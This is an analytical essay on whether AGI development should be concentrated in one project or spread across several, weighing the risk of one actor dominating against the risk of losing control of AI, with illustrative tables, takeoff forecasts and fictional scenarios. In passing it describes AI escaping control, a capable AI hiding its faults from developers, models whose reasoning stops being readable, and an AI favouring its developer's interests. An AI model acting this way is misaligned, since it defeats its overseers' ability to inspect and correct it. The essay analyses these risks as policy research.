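Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why voting shares should be fixed. If each person had a vote, a country could use advanced AI to multiply its population, perhaps with digital citizens, and take over the project. One vote per country would give small countries far too much power per person. Fixed shares could also become unfair as populations changed, so they would be temporary. Under the draft treaty, members would have until five years after AGI, or until 2045 if that comes first, to agree on a permanent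 arrangement.

The person who proposed the Intelsat design has since become more hesitant about it, and now gives more weight to the possibility that AI-driven progress in software will be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

### What would make the project keep its rules?

Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances "once it has huge amounts of power". A company that stops selling its best model may lose customers to a rival. A sole project has no rivals, so if it did the same it would only be breaking a policy, which it might persuade the government to change.

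Congress could give overseers legal power before the project became powerful. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether to merge projects but suggests a board of technical experts with binding authority over new training runs. At set checkpoints, the project would have to show that it was safe to continue, and both leaders and technical staff could call an emergency pause. Staff could also contest decisions anonymously through a representative. These rules would help against carelessness but would do less against a president who appointed a friendly board and replaced the staff with obedient AI.

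Forethought's Intelsat design adds physical obstacles. Half the computing power would be in America and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country could use kill switches in the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them between the founders, possibly by *secret sharing*.

A straight line shows how secret sharing works. The secret is the number at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each founding government gets a different point on the line. One point reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere, but any two points determine the line and reveal the number. A more complicated curve could require six of the nine founding governments to combine their points to recover the key to the weights.

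This protects a model in storage, but the project would normally have to decrypt the model to run it, and whoever controlled the data centre could try to copy it then. Forethought's author also suspects that America wouldn't accept foreign kill switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. Allies could also threaten to withhold chips and chip-making machines, though the threat would weaken if the project's AI became able to make them.

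Advocates of merging reply that a competitive market can be captured too. Aschenbrenner thinks the head of a private company with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the American government, and wouldn't need help from staff because AI would have replaced most of them. Forethought's 2026 note warns that a chief executive could also outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Aschenbrenner adds that AI companies' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them, presumably referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman.

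By contrast, he argues, the American army could already seize power if it wanted to. Laws, courts and generals who would refuse illegal orders restrain it, and nobody thinks private companies need their own nuclear arsenals as an extra check.

A coup has traditionally needed many people, but AI could remove that need. Nuclear weapons are a poor example of shared control. As Gibbons points out, an American president can order a nuclear strike alone, which most Americans are uncomfortable with and some members of Congress want to change. A government project with the same chain of command would put superintelligence under one person's control too.

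A captured company is easier to stop than a captured government, because the state can monitor a company and seize it by force. For this reason, Forethought's 2026 note concludes that a private company is the least likely kind of project to end up ruling the world. The note still favors governments over companies, because democracy is the best tested way of controlling political power. But it recommends that several democracies share control, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian.

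### Has the United States moved towards a merger?

A government can be heavily involved in AI development without merging the companies. Hadshar and Davidson mention defence contracts and public-private partnerships. They also suggest a central body whose approval companies would need before training much more capable AI. Such a body could slow every company at once while leaving several able to build frontier models. It would need protection from political pressure, or a president could use it to punish companies that refused abusive requests.

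Buying the companies would be very expensive. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed, and OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September, according to Basu. Belfield expects strong legal and political opposition to taking companies without paying the market price.

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, might offer a cheaper route to a single project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the president could use it to control who gets chips, and so effectively ban frontier training outside a government project, but notes that its feasibility is disputed. Belfield reads the act more narrowly, as a way to make companies complete government orders before any others.

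During 2026 the American government gained a great deal of influence over AI companies without merging them, mainly by restricting access to their best models. It also considered taking stakes in them. In June President Trump told reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Altman reportedly suggested that each leading company give the government 5% of its shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). When asked later about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump said, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

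A 5% government stake in Anthropic would have been worth $75 billion at its listing price but would carry little formal control. The greater risk to independence is that the government would own part of every leading project, so it would profit from their success and might be less eager to investigate them.

Some people want the government to go much further and nationalize AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Thierer (2026) disagrees in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, and notes that major technological revolutions eventually bring such demands.

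The White House Accord is closer to Thierer's position. Six separate companies signed it, and Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". As Basu noted, the text also mentions future "laws or regulations", but Congress could apply those to several companies without merging them.

Aschenbrenner expected the merged project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028, so it is too early to call him wrong. He was right that the US government would become heavily involved, but the companies remain separate. In a 2026 note, Forethought expects the government to step in if a private company is about to build AGI. A project set up that hurriedly would probably have no allied governments to check it.

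## In which transitions does having several projects help, and in which does it backfire?

A single project makes it easier for someone to dominate everyone else, while several projects tend to race and give AI more chances to escape control. Which danger is greater depends on how the transition to advanced AI goes, especially on how long takeoff lasts and how hard alignment turns out to be, neither of which is known yet.

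### The break-even point

Let D be how much an extra project lowers the chance of domination, and C how much it raises the chance of losing control of an AI. Let w be how bad domination is compared with losing control, so that w is 1 if they are equally bad and 0.5 if domination is half as bad. The extra project is worth having when

w × D > C

and it breaks even when w = C/D.

The table shows this calculation for going from two projects to three. Both columns use the same invented figures, in which somebody dominates the rest 15% of the time with two projects and 8% with three if people keep control of AI. The overall chance of domination is lower than these figures because nobody can dominate others with an AI that nobody controls.

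The middle column covers the case where misalignment is unlikely, in line with Hadshar and Davidson's estimate of under 10%. The last column covers the case where it is likely, using Gan's results for racing projects, which start from an illustrative example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

| | Misalignment unlikely | Misalignment likely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing control, two projects | 6% | 53% |
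| Chance of losing control, three projects | 9% | 75% |
| Overall chance of domination, two projects | 14.1% | 7.1% |
| Overall chance of domination, three projects | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Break-even value of w | 0.44 | 4.4 |

Someone who accepts the middle column should want the third project if domination is at least 44% as bad as losing control, while someone who accepts the last column should want it only if domination is more than four times as bad. The view that domination is that much worse is hard to defend but not absurd, since a cruel dictator might be worse than an indifferent machine. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, partly because keeping people alive would take so little effort.

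With these figures, a third project raises the chance of avoiding domination from 85% to 92%, provided people keep control. If losing control is as bad as domination, the third project is worth having as long as it causes a loss of control in less than 1 − 85/92, or about 8%, of the futures in which people would otherwise have kept it. It does so in about 3% of those futures in the middle column and nearly half in the last column.

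Pessimism about alignment therefore doesn't by itself justify having fewer projects. The choice depends on how much danger the extra project adds. Someone who expects people to lose control of AI 70% of the time with two projects and 71% with three should still want the third, because it eliminates only about 3% of the good futures. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that under current conditions AI is "more likely than not" to turn on us. He still opposes a monopoly or an oligopoly, because he wants a slowdown that would stop the projects from racing.

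### How long might takeoff last?

The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gave a median of two years from there to superintelligence, with about a one-in-five chance of it taking ten years or more. His median for AI that beats top human experts at nearly all mental work was about 1.25 years.

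In August 2026, the group updated its model to reflect that a company has to train an AI model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland then shortened the model's forecast because AI may also speed up the design and production of chips. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, set a minimum of six months for reaching expert-level AI in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for bottlenecks that the model leaves out. He also gave equal chances to a maximum of two years, five years, ten years or no maximum.

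All of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down. They are also the judgements of a few people who have long expected fast progress, so the wide range is more informative than the median. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to replace Claude. That is about a quarter of a two-year takeoff but only a twentieth of a ten-year one, so the value of a rival supplier depends heavily on how long the takeoff lasts.

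There may be some warning of a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes software engineers at the leading companies about twice as fast, and that the part of the speedup above 1 doubles every five months. He expects an automated coder to correspond to a speedup of about 20. The part above 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and would bring the automated coder in the spring of 2028. If the doubling time fell to two months, a fast takeoff would look more likely.

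### Slow takeoff with tractable alignment

Having several projects works best when progress is slow and developers can fix the faults they find. A project three months behind the leader still has useful AI, and customers have time to switch. Racing also does less harm, because a hurried company can usually correct its mistakes before its next model makes them more dangerous.

Domination is also less likely in a slow takeoff, so an extra project is less useful as a safeguard. Lifland considers slow takeoffs less pressing because people can deal with the resulting problems later. For example, a government could wait until one company was clearly pulling ahead before funding a competitor.

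Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. The scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. Three are discussed here, and the other two cover geopolitical competition and a rapid takeoff. The scenarios are stories, so they aren't evidence of what is likely, but each has two endings, and comparing them can show what makes the same situation turn out well or badly.

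"Plateau", a scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, describes slow, decentralised development. AI companies run short of good training data, and investors lose interest. In the better ending, cheap open models keep prices low and nobody gains a decisive advantage, so having many developers has few drawbacks. However, AI has already progressed much further than this scenario assumed.

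"Big AI" also describes a slow transition, but one in which five American companies dominate the market. In the better ending, a European developer called NimbusAI trains a model that rivals theirs at most popular tasks. When one American company leaves Europe over regulation, the other four stay, and dissatisfied customers can use slightly worse European or community-built models.

In the other ending, an American order bars cloud companies from hosting large training runs for open-weight models. Europe has no good alternative, and the five companies are rumoured to have divided the market among themselves. When the EU refuses to weaken its rules, American companies start suspending their services there, and Europe struggles to keep essential digital services running.

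Both endings of the scenario have five American companies, but the better ending also has a competent developer outside the United States. This suggests that in a slow takeoff an independent project can be useful even if it is slightly behind, and that a sixth American company might add less than a first European one. However, the scenario is too pessimistic about China. It puts Chinese companies more than a year behind by early 2027, whereas Moonshot was about three months behind the best public models in December 2026.

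Signs of this transition would be public models that stay within months of one another, customers who switch between them, and faults that disappear once developers work on them. The last sign is the least reliable, because a capable AI might learn to hide a fault instead.

### Slow takeoff with hard alignment

If alignment is hard, each month of delay is more valuable, but competitors make it harder to delay. Kokotajlo expects developers to need several halts on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to restart some training runs with a different design. He thinks even a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough. A company with equally advanced rivals could fall behind the first time it halts.

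A slow takeoff leaves time for governments to impose a common limit, under which several projects can check each other without racing. If governments don't impose one, having several projects will probably do more harm than good, since the projects will have years in which to cut corners.

Kokotajlo expects slower, published research to let followers catch up anyway, so on this view governments should pace AI before they subsidise any followers.

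"Diplomacy", another of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, shows how a limit can backfire. A fictional company, EthosAI, announces in 2029 that it can no longer make its newest model safe. It asks the American and Chinese governments to ban all models above a certain capability, including those that companies use only internally. The governments restrict the release of better models but refuse to stop internal development.

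In the worse ending, this leaves academics and foreign safety institutes trying to align systems they can't use. The newest models have also stopped reasoning in readable text, so even their developers have trouble inspecting them. The projects still exist, but outsiders have lost the access that made having several of them useful. In the better ending, researchers find and share a way to detect deception, and a treaty then licenses a few companies to build more advanced AI. That solves the safety problem but leaves many people worried about the power of the licensed companies.

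The clearest sign that alignment is hard would be the same fault returning in successive generations of models after each developer thought it had fixed the problem. Another sign would be safety staff at several companies independently asking for a halt.

### Fast takeoff with a clear leader

If one company is far ahead when takeoff begins and its lead keeps growing, adding weaker projects does little to prevent domination. If a new follower lowers the chance of domination only from 40% to 39%, it is worth having only if it ruins less than 1.6% of the otherwise good futures. It could easily ruin more than that by leaking its model or by releasing something dangerous to win customers.

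Lifland points out that in a fast takeoff there may be a moment when one actor, or a small group, can determine the future. Many different AIs might exist afterwards, but all of them would result from what that actor or group chose. One could not then tell from the number of AI companies ten years later whether power had been shared when the future was decided.

Governments would do better to reduce what the leader can do alone. One way is Cotra's rule that companies must sell the models they use. The AI Futures Project suggests another rule, which would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The public could then get a new model before its maker's researchers did. This rule would hold companies back more in a fast takeoff, when AI improves more in nine months, and only a little in a slow one.

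The warning sign is a gap between the leader's internal AI and everyone else's that grows with each generation. Outsiders can't measure that gap unless auditors have access to internal models. A cruder sign is that the leader stops selling its best models while its rivals keep selling theirs.

### Fast takeoff with level rivals

When evenly matched projects enter a fast takeoff together, having a rival protects most against domination, because either one without a rival might soon be unstoppable. But racing is also worst in this case. A three-month halt to investigate a deceptive model would take up an eighth of a two-year takeoff. In Gan's model, projects race even harder than in the main scenario if takeoff at full speed would last less than about 13 months and a head start is still worth as much.

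People who are optimistic about alignment and people who aren't disagree most about this case. Adding the third project in the earlier table is a good idea if misalignment is unlikely, but a terrible one if racing makes losing control much more likely. Evenly matched projects may also not stay that way for long, since small leads grow quickly near the end of takeoff. The world could then take on all the risks of racing and still end up with a dominant company.

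A limit on risk could make three companies safer than two that race without one. In the AI Futures Project's example, outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government caps it at an average of about 1% a month. This lowers the total risk for three companies from 75% to around 40% while keeping them ahead of China. With the invented figures for domination, the chance of avoiding both disasters is then 0.60 × 0.92, or 55%, compared with 40% for two companies without a cap. This result requires that the assessors are competent and that the government doesn't use them to punish companies it dislikes.

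The group also considers a simpler rule that would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research they publish. Auditors could check this more easily than a risk estimate. But the rule would slow AI mostly early in takeoff, when a slowdown is least useful.

We would be in this situation if two or more companies had automated most of their research and none could stay ahead for more than a few weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI may be approaching it, but their secrecy about unreleased models makes it hard to tell.

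### Projects under one government's command

Several projects that answer to the same government can still protect both people and the government itself from an ambitious chief executive. In "Diplomacy", the American military tests an AI system for logistics and targeting and finds that it keeps recommending strategies that favour its developer. A second supplier's system would give the military something to compare it with.

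Several projects in the same country offer much less protection against a government that can command them all, and they may still race one another for customers and contracts. For someone who mainly fears a dictatorial government, adding projects in the same country therefore brings most of the drawbacks and little of the benefit.

A government moves towards such command when it decides who may use a model, keeps its reasons secret and demands access that no court or legislature has. The American government did the first two in 2026, but courts have ruled against it at least once, so it is still some way from such command.

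### Rivalry between states

Two states with comparable AI might deter each other, as nuclear powers do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. No state would bid for dominance, because it would fear that its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by corrupting a training run through a cyberattack or by bombing a data centre. The rivals would have reason to do so whether they expected the project to succeed or to lose control of its AI, since either outcome would threaten their survival.

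Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, but call it only "potentially stable". To keep it stable, they recommend that states agree in advance how they would respond to each kind of provocation, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them.

The weakness is timing. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state might act "before their window closes", while it can still stop its rival. Suppose, as an invented example, that a state would lose 100 units if it were dominated, that sabotage would succeed 80% of the time, and that the state would lose 30 units to retaliation whether or not the sabotage succeeded. If p is the chance that the rival will gain a decisive advantage unless somebody stops it, sabotage prevents an expected loss of 80p and causes a loss of 30, so it is worthwhile when p is above 37.5%.

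Now suppose the rival is moving its computers underground, so that sabotage next year would succeed only 40% of the time. Sabotage would then be worthwhile only if p were above 75%. A state that puts p at 50% has a reason to attack now, even if it would rather wait for better evidence.

Rough equality between states is more dangerous if takeoff is fast, because each can reasonably fear that the other is about to pull away. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could put the chance that the same rival is about to pull away at 20% and 60%. Both sides in a crisis might also expect to win, especially if one had secretly hacked the other.

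Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect submarines and missile launchers even from superintelligence, and others who expect spies to make any lead short-lived. If these skeptics are right, p will stay low. But a government could still start a war because it falsely believes its rival is about to strike.

The number of projects inside each country also affects this. If a country has one project, a saboteur has an 80% chance of stopping it. If it has three, and the saboteur has an independent 80% chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping all three is only 51%. In the example, sabotage would then be worthwhile only if p were above 59%. Having several projects therefore makes a country a less tempting target, but it also weakens the threat of sabotage that keeps the country from making a bid for dominance.

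On balance, having comparable projects in two states is a safeguard against one of them ruling the world, as long as progress is slow and visible enough that neither panics. If progress is fast and secret, equality between the projects could lead to war. Warning signs would be governments secretly merging their AI companies, moving data centres to protected sites or threatening each other's data centres. The AI Futures Project had expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026. Its August review found no sign of this, though the reviewers say they are not experts on China. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is determined to race to superintelligence, and advise the United States not to provoke it into doing so.

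The United States may also have more room to slow down than it fears. The AI Futures Project argues that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer good ideas to steal.

### Cheap attack and costly defence

Having AI as good as the attacker's helps little against a weapon that is much easier to use than to stop. Lifland gives an extreme example from physics, vacuum decay, a change in empty space that would destroy everything and that somebody with superintelligence might set off. Nobody knows whether this is possible, but Lifland doubts that we can rule out every weapon of this kind. He therefore expects the world to need much stronger global rules, even if there are many AIs.

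If any single project could cause a disaster, adding projects backfires unless a common authority controls the dangerous abilities. The number of people who can use a model without safeguards probably matters even more than the number of projects, so three companies that guard their models might be safer than one that publishes its weights.

In the worse ending of "Plateau", OmniAI, a fictional American company, publishes a model that is good at finding software flaws, with protections that make it hard to retrain for crime. Within months a group of researchers removes the protections, and uncensored copies spread online. Criminals use these to attack shops, delivery networks and town councils. Developers with closed models then sell the victims defensive AI. Having several suppliers therefore helps, but only after a lot of damage and mostly for those who can pay.

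A government could test whether attack has become easier than defence by giving the same AI to a team of attackers and a team of defenders and seeing who wins. It would have to repeat the test for each kind of attack, since defenders may do much better against hacking than against a new biological virus.

### Two, three or more?

The table compares one to five projects by the chance of avoiding both domination and loss of control. The figures for domination are again invented. In the column for unlikely misalignment, the risk of losing control rises from 4% with one project to 6, 9, 11 and 13% as projects are added. The racing column uses Gan's main results of 6, 53, 75, 81 and 81%. The last column assumes that a shared rule on speed holds the risk to 2% for each project, which is about what Gan finds for three projects.

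| Projects | Domination if people keep control | Good outcome, misalignment unlikely | Good outcome, misalignment likely, racing | Good outcome, misalignment likely, common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 58% | 56% | 59% |
| 2 | 15% | 80% | 40% | 82% |
| 3 | 8% | 84% | 23% | 86% |
| 4 | 6% | 84% | 18% | 86% |
| 5 | 5% | 83% | 18% | 86% |

Having several projects helps if misalignment is unlikely or if a common rule stops the projects from racing. Most of the benefit comes from adding a second project. A third adds a little more, and further projects make hardly any difference. If misalignment is likely and the projects race, a single project is best. But that result assumes that a merged project has no foreign rival, which no country can ensure by itself.

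If good rules could cut the 40% for a single project to 10%, one project would have an 86% chance of a good outcome in the column for unlikely misalignment and 88% under a common rule, slightly better than any larger number of projects. The choice between one and several therefore depends largely on whether anybody can write rules that a single project couldn't later ignore.

Projects can also fail or merge, so a government that wants two at the end of takeoff should start with more than two. If each project has an independent 20% chance of dropping out, the chance that at least two remain is 64% if the government starts with two, 90% with three and 97% with four.

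Three projects seem a reasonable target, provided they share a limit on speed or risk and at least one is outside the control of the others' government. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google meet that target in number today, but all three are American and no binding limit applies to them. An agreement on pace, or a strong project in another country, would do more for the world's safety than a fourth American company.
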